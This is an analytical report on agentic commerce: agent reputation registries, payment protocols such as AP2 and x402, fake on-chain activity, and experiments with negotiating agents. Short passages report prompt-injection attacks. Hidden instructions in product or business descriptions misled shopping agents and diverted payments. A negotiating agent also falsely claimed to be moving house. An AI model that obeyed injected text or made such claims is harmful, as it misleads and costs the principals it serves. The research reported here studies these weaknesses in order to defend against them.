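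Validation could provide stronger evidence than reviews, but Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on the main networks they studied. Some work would also be harder to validate. A checker can repeat a calculation, but needs independent evidence from the port to verify a report that twelve ships are waiting at Marseille.

### What the registries held by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch on each blockchain to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews.

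| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
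| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many are at work. The second row counts services that an agent's file lists, whether or not they respond, although the paper's abstract calls them "live". Even 3%, 4% and 15% may therefore be too high. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain most had a valid file, but tens of thousands of them shared the same description of a trading agent.

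An entry may be empty for innocent reasons. A developer may reserve a number before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different accounts.

On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged 59.2% amounts to only 45 accounts, which together wrote more than 28,000 reviews.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

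Sybil identities are accounts run by one party to look like many independent ones. A new blockchain account usually needs some currency before it can pay its first fee, so to find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer's account, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They grouped and flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same source, and joined trails across the three blockchains. They ignored smart contracts as sources, since unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

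Accounts funded from the same source may still belong to different people, because a cryptocurrency exchange or a sponsor may send many unrelated customers their first coins. The method can also miss people who control several accounts if they fund each one from a different place. The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

Some reviewers' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. On Ethereum, nine accounts with a common source wrote 90 reviews of three agents.

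But the flagged reviewers didn't always favor the agents they reviewed. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviews and recalculated the scores of agents that had other reviews. The median change on Ethereum was a fall of 11 points, which suggests that the flagged reviews had inflated scores there. On BNB Smart Chain the median change was a rise of about 9 points, and on Base it was close to zero. Some of the activity may have been automated rating rather than an attempt to promote particular agents. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

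### What a usable score needs

Even without the flags, there is a case against relying on these reviews. Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an agent's average score must meet to be trustworthy, and found that the Reputation Registry met none of them.

**Commensurability** means that the scores in an average measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers record almost any number under any label. On Base, 764 scores were above 100, and 730 of those were amounts of revenue. Even under the single label "review", some people on Ethereum seem to have scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Averaging a 4 with an 86 gives 45, which looks like a mediocre score even though both reviewers may have been satisfied.

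**Robustness** means that a few hostile reviewers can't move the score as far as they like. An ordinary average fails this test when scores have no sensible limit. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single new review can move the average to any target *t* if its score is:

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One further review with a score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the software accepts numbers far larger than that. A limit of 100 would rule out such a review, but it wouldn't stop somebody from posting several perfect ones. The number of perfect scores needed to raise the average to *t* is:

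*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with four reviews averaging 80 would need four more perfect scores to raise its average to 90. On Base, those four scores would cost about one cent in total. The median agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90.

**Groundedness** means that each review follows a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some honest customers may not have attached proof, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had sent the type of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had done so during the study period, and some of them may not have paid the agent they reviewed, because the check counted payments to anyone.

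**Economic soundness** means that faking a score costs more than the faker can gain. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a fake review, so the condition fails. But 70 cents is so little to steal that the study can't show how hard people would work to cheat if typical agents earned thousands of dollars, though the temptation would presumably be greater.

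ERC-8004's specification warns that a plain average of reviews is open to Sybil identities. An agent that asks the software for a summary must name the reviewers to include. This would work well for an agent that already knew some honest reviewers, but an agent among strangers would still have to decide which reviewers to trust. The standard's designers expected others to build systems for rating reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these had yet to emerge.

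Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and the median rating instead of the average, so that a cheat would need to control about half the reviews. They also recommend linking each review to a payment or task that others can verify. That would make faking reviews more expensive, but a supplier could still pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the fees. Another suggestion is to have reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their review, but this requires someone to decide the disputes.

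### Agents that a card network vouches for

Card networks avoid much of the problem with reviews by approving agents themselves. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a way for merchants to tell "Visa-approved" agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests with a secret key. The merchant, or the company that delivers its web pages, then checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains. The signed message also shows that the agent is there to look up or buy a particular product, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*.

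A fraudster can create a thousand keys at almost no cost, but none will pass the merchant's check until Visa approves it. Approval is only as reliable as Visa's vetting, and it gives the agent no evidence of whether the merchant is honest. It does give the merchant a known company to complain to, which the merchant wouldn't have when dealing with an anonymous blockchain account.

The signing method is an open web standard. Visa's protocol follows Web Bot Auth, a way for automated programs to sign their web requests, and Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express plan to use it too. In its launch announcement, Visa limited the first specifications to its own network but said it was working with Coinbase to make them compatible with x402, so that a vouched-for identity could also accompany a stablecoin payment. Some proposals go further and would make identifiers compulsory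 for agents.

Outsiders can check a company's approval decisions less easily than the entries in a public registry. Xiong and colleagues were able to expose the fake reviews on ERC-8004 because every registration and review is public. A card network's refusals don't appear on a public ledger, so an outsider who suspects that it favours large developers has to ask the network for the evidence. For now, though, the network's private registry is probably a better guide than ERC-8004 to whether an agent is genuine.

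### What agents can supply for themselves

An agent can sometimes rely on its memory of past dealings with a supplier instead of public reviews or a card network, and nobody else can fill that memory with fake customers. In the earlier example, the importer lost $90 to nine days of stale port data. An agent that checked the time stamp on each two-cent reply and stopped buying after ten stale ones would have lost 20 cents. It wouldn't need a court or a review, as long as the time stamps were honest and it could find another supplier.

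Premise 1 is therefore already plausible for small, repeated purchases that an agent can check for itself. A2A lets agents exchange requests, secret keys let them recognise each other next time, and the threat of lost business partly substitutes for a court.

This approach works badly for a single large purchase. If the importer's agent wants to spend $5,000 on ten years of port records from a stranger, it may not discover a fault until after it has paid, and the supplier may not care about a second sale. The agent needs either evidence of the supplier's reputation that is hard to fake or someone who will make the supplier pay for a fault. ERC-8004 reviews were not reliable evidence of reputation in the system's first months. For now, agents making large purchases from strangers need outside help, such as a card network's approval, a deposit held by someone both sides trust, or a company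 that the importer can sue.

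## How agents pay, and how much they pay one another

Since 2025, companies have published several protocols that let agents pay suppliers. One of them, x402, leaves a public record of every payment, which researchers have used to test whether agents are really buying from one another. Under Premise 2, dealings should move to agent channels where this is cheaper or faster. So far the record contains a huge number of payments, but researchers can trace very little of the money to a customer buying something from an independent seller.

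### Permission, checkout and payment

A person who buys shoes online with her own card gives permission for the purchase, agrees an order with the shop and starts a transfer of money at almost the same time. When an agent buys the shoes, these steps become separate, because the shop can no longer assume that whoever places the order has the right to spend the money. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), which records a meeting held in June, places the four main payment standards at different layers of a payment.

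| Job | Question it answers | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Did the principal allow this purchase? | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) |
| Checking out | What exactly is the order, and what does it cost? | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) |
| Moving money | How does the payment reach the seller? | x402, or an ordinary card payment |

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers more of the sale, starting with what a business offers. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the version of 25 August 2026 can carry AP2 mandates if both sides support them. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and Tempo launched in March 2026, resembles x402 but can also accept card payments through an extension built by Visa.

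### What an AP2 mandate authorises

A mandate is a signed digital record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. She may be asleep at that moment, so she has to authorise the purchase in advance:

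1. The agent writes down the conditions as it understands them and shows them to the user on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model.
2. The user signs an "open" version of each mandate, with her conditions for the tickets in one and her budget in the other. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
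4. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate for this order. Both include a short code calculated from the merchant's signed order, and the code would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers this order.
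6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which could later serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the user is available, she can approve the finished order herself, and the agent doesn't need the open mandates. In both cases ordinary code must do the checking, because AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker. The agent shows each company only the conditions that company needs to check. This could save the user money, since a merchant that knew her limit was $1,000 would have little reason to charge $700.

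The signatures can't show that the agent chose well. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, cites experiments in which malicious text in a product description misled AP2-style shopping agents. If such text led the agent to buy the worst seats that met the user's conditions, every check in the list would still succeed. Sfiris adds that a mandate can be genuine while the price or stock information behind the order is out of date.

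AP2 is still at an early stage. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google has handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, where two working groups are now developing it. The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that deals with payments.

### Checkout through an assistant

According to Sfiris, when a customer buys through ACP, her AI assistant sends the order and a payment credential to the seller, which keeps using its own order system and payment processor.

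An ACP purchase mostly automates dealings within existing institutions. The customer still buys from an ordinary shop, which takes the payment, and she can complain to the shop or her card company if the goods don't arrive. A payment through x402, by contrast, can do without the shop's checkout page, the customer account and the card company.

### One payment through x402

Suppose the fruit importer's agent wants the current queue at Marseille. The payment goes through these steps:

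1. The agent asks the supplier's server for the data, much as a browser asks for a web page.
2. The server replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and its terms. These include the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay.
3. If the agent accepts the terms, it signs an authorisation to move that sum to that address. No money has moved yet.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
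5. A facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, which is what the blockchain charges for recording a transaction.
6. The stablecoin's smart contract moves the money from the agent's wallet to the supplier's. This is the settlement.
7. The server delivers the data.

The x402 protocol uses the web's 402 status code, which dates from 1997. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the engineers who built the web reserved the code for a time when people would routinely pay for pages online, but card fees made such small payments uneconomic and websites turned to advertising instead. The developers of x402 announced a second version of the protocol on 11 December 2025.

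Only the settlement appears on the blockchain. The request, the terms and the data pass directly between the agent and the server, so the public record would look the same if the supplier took the money and sent nothing. x402 also does not require an AI agent. Hodge notes that anyone can write a simple script that makes the same requests and leaves an identical record.

An x402 payment doesn't require a person's approval, but a principal can add that protection. In a sample purchase in AP2's documentation, a user sets limits through mandates and the agent then pays over x402.

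### What 500 requests cost

The case for x402 rests largely on the cost of very small payments. Suppose a supplier charges a tenth of a cent per request and the importer's agent makes 500 requests, for a total of 50 cents. US sellers commonly pay a fee of 2.9% of the price plus 30 cents on an online card payment.

Ling and colleagues estimated that the network fees for 136,708,672 x402 settlements came to $355,583, or about $0.0026 each, based on 39 payments from a single day in June 2026. Their second estimate, based on 612 payments spread across facilitators and months, was $142,996, or about $0.0010 each. The second is probably more accurate because network fees were lower in the busiest months.

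| Way of paying for 500 requests | Fees | Fees as a share of the 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Card, one charge per request | $150.01 | About 30,000% |
| Card, one charge for all 500 | $0.31 | 63% |
| x402, first estimate | $1.30 | 260% |
| x402, second estimate | $0.52 | 105% |

For single requests, x402 is more than a hundred times cheaper than a card. The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* reports that a study by Visa and the data firm Artemis also found that fixed card fees make payments under a dollar uneconomic. But on either estimate the network fee is more than the price of the request, which buyers and sellers don't notice because the facilitator pays the fee. At two cents per request, the price in the importer's original deal, the fee would be 5% to 13% of the price, which a supplier could more easily bear.

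A single card charge for all 500 requests would cost less than 500 separate x402 payments. A supplier with a regular customer can add up the requests and send a monthly bill, and some x402 sellers also combine purchases into one payment. Paying for each request is most useful between strangers, when the supplier won't give credit and the buyer doesn't want to open an account or pay in advance. x402 is therefore cheaper in fewer cases than the comparison with individual card charges suggests.

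The subsidy has also shrunk. Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, and Ling and colleagues found that the largest sustained fall in payments began that day. But some of the largest operators were winding down at about the same time, so the study doesn't show how much of the fall the charge caused.

### Counting x402 payments

Ling and colleagues studied x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The ledger doesn't label x402 payments, so they counted transfers of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, that used the kind of signed authorisation in step 3 and came through one of 30 known facilitators. This gave 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million.

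The second condition greatly affects the total, which would have been $772 million without it. Counting every USDC transfer sent by any address that ever submitted such an authorisation would have given $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402.

Even a careful count of payments is weak evidence of demand, because somebody who controls both the buyer's and the seller's wallet can make as many payments as they like and keep the money. They have reason to do so because public rankings order x402 services by their number of completed payments, and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens also cite the number. Inflating the count cost almost nothing while facilitators covered all the fees.

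Investigators who look for fake trading on cryptocurrency exchanges usually search for accounts that trade around the clock, at regular intervals and in identical amounts. They also check whether one source has funded many accounts, as Xiong and colleagues did with reviewers. An agent making genuine payments can show all of these signs. The importer's agent pays two cents about every three minutes, day and night, and a company that runs agents for many customers may well fund all their wallets from one account.

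### Following the money

Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They traced the transfers that funded each paying wallet, the x402 payments, and the recipients' later transfers of the money. A genuine seller has no reason to send its income back to the account that funded its customers.

They put wallets in the same group if the wallets shared a funder that served almost nobody else, or if their addresses had an improbable pattern in common. Exchanges and other services that fund many unrelated people didn't count as shared funders. The researchers then sorted every payment into one of three classes:

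| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any group the payer belongs to | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

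Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets. In November 2025 they paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November.

The largest internal group belonged to a service that advertises itself as lnpay. A single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, an average of about 94,000 each, and none to an outside seller. The main address received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder. The remaining $6,917 comes to about two hundredths of a cent per payment.

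Because some money left the group, the researchers classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious. The payments might be innocent if a company that holds money for real customers, whom the ledger doesn't show, is using x402 to keep its own accounts. Even then, they would be bookkeeping between the company's own wallets, not 31.6 million separate purchases.

The classification is fairly robust. Some groups were classed as internal based only on shared funding, without a second sign such as money returning to the funder. If all the payments in those groups were really between independent parties, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 84.98% to 72.38%.

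### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues put the remaining independent buying at no more than $20.3 million, which is everything they couldn't prove to be fictitious. That total includes internal payments, even though they may not be genuine. Without them, the ceiling is $12.8 million.

Only $187,861 of the unattributed money, about $670 a day, went to services listed in the Bazaar, a catalogue that Coinbase runs so that agents can find x402 sellers. The rest went to addresses that might belong to unlisted services or to ordinary people moving their own money.

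Independent activity could total less than the $187,861 that Ling and colleagues treat as its lower bound, because a seller could pay itself from a wallet that they failed to link to it. They acknowledge that finding no link doesn't prove that two parties are unrelated. Counting real services outside the Bazaar would raise the figure.

To study the unattributed payments, the researchers trained a statistical model on the behaviour of 438 payers whom seven people had labelled as genuine or manufactured. The model classified about 88% of the unattributed payers as manufactured. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers warn, the labellers may have shared a mistaken idea of what a real agent looks like.

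Customers of the listed services paid much more often at some hours than at others, while payments classed as fictitious or internal continued at an almost constant rate day and night. So people's daily routines probably still drive much of the identifiable demand, whether those people run simple scripts or start agents when they need them.

The supply of services looks thin as well. In June 2026 the Bazaar had 25,163 listings for Base, but they led to only 811 different payment addresses. Of these, 624 had received an x402 payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two mass-produced sets made up 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Only about half of the 910 websites behind the listings replied with a request for payment when contacted.

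### Separate hubs

Ling and colleagues mapped all the x402 payments to see whether they resembled those in a marketplace, where sellers compete for the same customers and a business that sells to one party often buys from another. They found separate hubs, each paid by many wallets that paid almost nobody else. The 20 largest hubs and their payers accounted for 93% of payments.

Hardly any money flowed in both directions between the same two parties, and few recipients passed money on to other sellers through x402. Among the 40 largest hubs, a typical pair shared no payers. The pattern was similar on Solana, a second blockchain, where 95% of payers sent at least nine tenths of their payments to a single recipient.

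This shape counts against reading the data as an economy in which agents compare sellers, switch between them and resell what they buy. Premise 1 would need such an economy for agents to function as a market. The shape doesn't prove that the payments are fake, though. An electricity company and its customers would look much the same on such a map, since households pay the company and don't trade with one another.

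On Base, the number of different x402 payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, even though the number of payments grew. Over the same months, the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 832.

### Who relays the payments

Anyone can set up a facilitator, but a few companies relay most settlements. On Base, Coinbase relayed 63.54% of settlements, and the three largest facilitators together relayed about 89%. On Solana, Dexter relayed 67.72%.

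The ledger partly hides this concentration because a facilitator can spread its work over many addresses, as Coinbase did with 40. The 129 addresses that relayed payments on Base therefore make the market look more competitive than it was. Nine of them had shares within about 0.02 percentage points of one another, and independent companies would be very unlikely to match that closely by chance. Ling and colleagues concluded that one operator was dividing its traffic evenly among the nine.

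A facilitator can refuse to relay a payment but can't redirect it, since the buyer has signed for a fixed sum to a named address. Being able to refuse gives Coinbase some power over who gets paid, especially as it also runs the main catalogue. The extent of that power is hard to judge because most of the traffic is fictitious or internal, and nobody knows Coinbase's share of the rest.

### Why the totals differ

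In a study commissioned by Visa and released in July 2026, Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 payments, totalling $15.0 million, between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, excluding activity it identified as fake or as testing. Visa describes these totals as a real look at sustained demand from machines, which is much more optimistic than the conclusion of Ling and colleagues.

The two studies cover different dates and filter payments differently, and Artemis included Solana and Polygon as well as Base. According to Four Pillars, Artemis doesn't publish its detailed filtering rules in case projects use them to avoid detection. From November 2025 to early February 2026, its filter marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as manipulated.

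The dollar totals are fairly close, since Artemis's $15.0 million lies between the $12.8 million and $20.3 million ceilings for Base. The payment counts differ much more. Ling and colleagues found 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base and counted another 49.5 million payments on Solana, which they didn't sort into classes. Even if all of these passed Artemis's filter, nearly 40 million of its 109.6 million payments would be unexplained, and Polygon seems too small to account for most of them. Artemis therefore probably accepted many small payments on Base that Ling and colleagues would class as internal, but outsiders can't check this without the filter's rules.

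Visa also states in its summary that the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out to about 14 cents per payment. The first totals for MPP are even smaller, at about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in its first few weeks.

Hodge removed payments from wallets to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of likely commerce across three blockchains, of which Hodge estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% came from AI agents. Even for the higher estimate, Hodge counted a payer as a possible agent only if it paid varying amounts, assuming that a real agent tries different services. The importer's agent, which pays one supplier two cents each time, would be excluded, so the true share could be higher.

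| Count | Period and blockchains | What it includes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026; Base | All payments through known facilitators | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | The same | Unattributed payments only | $12.8 million |
| Ling and colleagues | The same | Unattributed payments to listed services | $187,861 |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026; mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Payments that passed Artemis's filter | $15.0 million |
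| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026; Base, Solana and Polygon | Likely commerce | $25.6 million |
| Hodge | The same | Likely commerce by apparent agents | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

Almost nine tenths of the $2.6 billion that Bitquery reported for August 2026 passed through one contract that moves tokens between blockchains. Bitquery attributed seven tenths of the month's payments to agents on Base and Polygon, but those payments totaled only about $57,000.

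Later figures from Artemis show no steady growth in the value of payments. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a newer total, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for roughly 90% of the spending. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly value fell 77% from its peak, although the number of payments later recovered to 2.89 million a month.

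### Purchases at ordinary shops

All these figures leave out what agents buy for consumers with cards. Card payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can't count them in the same way. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* surveyed consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and about one in three expected to use AI shopping assistants regularly. That is evidence of interest, but people don't always do what they tell a survey they will, and someone who asks an assistant to compare washing machines may still buy one herself.

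Consumers may not yet delegate many whole purchases to agents. In the evaluations that Sfiris reviews, shopping agents did poorly at choosing products for a particular person, especially when they had to compare prices and reviews from several sources. Their choices also depended on where a product appeared on the page.

Still, the amounts could easily exceed the traceable part of x402. Fewer than 1,900 purchases of $100 would be worth more than the $187,861 that reached listed services on Base in 280 days. Card companies may be able to count such purchases, because AP2 lets a payment carry a signal that an agent took part. Until they publish reliable figures, the size of this trade is unknown, and x402's small size is not evidence that this trade is small too.

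### Whether dealings have moved

For premise 2, the x402 data show that being cheap and available isn't enough for a payment channel to attract much business. Researchers can trace only a few hundred dollars a day to recognisable services, even though sellers could list services for agents, buyers could pay without opening an account, and somebody else covered the fees for months.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that the technology is new and that companies take years to change how they buy. Card payments and monthly bills also already work well for regular customers, so much of the trade between agents may go through channels that these studies don't measure. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that dealings have already moved to x402 on a large scale, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they will move once more sellers offer something that agents need.

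### What a public ledger leaves out

According to Premise 3, dealings become less legible when they move. A public blockchain seems to be a counterexample, because anyone can read every payment. Ling and colleagues used this public record to expose millions of payments that wallets made to themselves, which would have been much harder with a company's private records.

But even with the complete ledger, their upper estimate of independent activity is more than a hundred times their lower one. More counting wouldn't close the gap, because the ledger doesn't record who controls a wallet, what the payer bought or whether it arrived. Hodge notes that agents' owners can declare their addresses in public registries but mostly don't. The payments also get past many existing controls, because each payment is too small to attract attention and there are too many for a person to review.

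Much of the information missing from the ledger exists elsewhere. The importer may keep mandates that show what it authorised, and the supplier's server may have a log of what it delivered. An auditor with both records and the ledger could reconstruct the purchase. A rival supplier with only the ledger would see two cents move between two addresses, and couldn't tell whether it had lost a customer or one company had moved money between its own accounts.

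## Markets in which agents bargain on both sides

In a market, outsiders can observe a price and compare the terms that different sellers offer, so a newcomer can judge whether to buy, sell or stay away. Someone who only sees two cents move between two addresses learns that a payment took place, but not what the next buyer would have to pay for the same data. When the fruit importer's agent and one supplier's agent settle on two cents per request in private messages, they are bargaining bilaterally, and nobody else can use the price they reach.

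Sellers can also collude when everyone can compare their posted prices. They do so by holding prices above the competitive level, either by agreement or because each has learned that undercutting the others is unprofitable. So for premise 1 to hold for markets, agents that can close deals must also be able to find good matches among many offers, at prices that competition keeps in check. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in simulations but in one case with real goods.

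### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents, which also ran on Claude, then posted listings on the office's Slack messaging system, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals without checking with anyone. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

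Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the four versions counted, an all-Opus one, and Anthropic didn't tell anyone which until the end. In that version, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

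This is good evidence that agents can match buyers with sellers and agree on prices for cheap second-hand goods, although they made some odd choices. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The traders didn't need a reputation system or deposits, as strangers would, because they were colleagues who had to face one another at the handover, and Anthropic set the rules and paid out the balances.

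### What a weaker agent cost

The two mixed versions let Anthropic compare the models on the same people and the same items.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $3.64 higher | 44 items that sold in both mixed versions, once through each model |
| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 782 deals in all four versions |
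| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | The same 782 deals |
| Deals completed per person | About two more | Both mixed versions |

The median item sold for $12 and the average was $20.05, so $2.68 is about 22% of the median price and 13% of the average. Anthropic reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. This comparison is less reliable because the two averages cover different items. Even the like-for-like estimates may overstate how well Opus haggled, since it may have found more eager buyers.

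An employee with a weaker agent couldn't easily make up for it by telling the agent to be tough. People who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

### Reading every message and missing the loss

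Staff could read two of the four versions in Slack, one with only Opus agents and one with both models. An employee with a Haiku agent could therefore have read each message in which it made a concession. Anthropic doesn't report how many people read the messages.

In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Each conversation might have looked like ordinary haggling, so reading the messages wouldn't have revealed much. Someone could see the $27 loss only by comparing the two results, and most markets don't provide a second result for comparison.

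The employees saw their results from all four versions before answering a survey, but they didn't know which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings support this only weakly, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so a modest tendency to notice could have gone undetected. The near-identical fairness scores are stronger evidence, although a person may rate a deal as fair and still suspect that a better negotiator would have got more.

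Some messages were also misleading if taken literally, even though their wording was clear. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

If people could read the logs of a negotiation, they still might not know whether they got a good deal. Finding out requires running different agents on the same item, as Anthropic did. The employees also couldn't contest a deal while it was under way, because the agents never came back to them for approval.

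### Choosing among hundreds of businesses

An office market is a poor test of whether agents can search a large market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project based mainly at Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were all fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that served a particular dish and had live music. The agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers with prices and paid for one.

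The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained. If the business met every requirement, they valued the order at twice its average price, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price paid. If the business missed any requirement, the order was worth nothing and the customer lost the money.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The leading commercial models did worse when agents searched more realistically, writing their own queries and paging through lists of ten. They still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements, so customers gained more from talking to the businesses' agents than they could from a list of prices.

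Agents chose worse when they had longer lists of search results. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better. Shahidi and colleagues base their economic case for agents partly on how easily agents can search, but easy search helps little if an agent can't make good use of the results.

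### The advantage of answering first

Bansal and colleagues also found that agents favoured whichever proposal reached them first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and hardly ever accepting the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The ratio was only 4.5 in the most balanced result, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

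It is less clear how much quality the agents would give up for speed. A related test of whether agents preferred businesses at the top of a list used three identical businesses. If the proposals in the speed test were also identical, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. The losses from longer lists are better evidence of harm, and the researchers suspect that agents caused part of these losses by accepting early, poor offers.

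If real agents behave this way, a supplier will earn more from a faster server than from better data. The importer's old tender avoided this problem because the buyers read all five bids together after a deadline. A marketplace could do the same by holding proposals for a few seconds and delivering them at once.

Some agents were also vulnerable to deception. The researchers let some businesses claim fake awards or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but the hidden instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller models.

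All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers need to repeat the tests with current ones. The simulated customers also bought only once and did not learn from their mistakes. In a real market, an importer's agent that bought stale data from the fastest supplier could try another supplier the next day.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

A market may match people well and still overcharge them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market with four sellers, each of whom pays 1.00 to make a unit. Competition would bring the price to 1.33, and each seller would earn 0.08 per round. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05, and each seller would earn 0.20.

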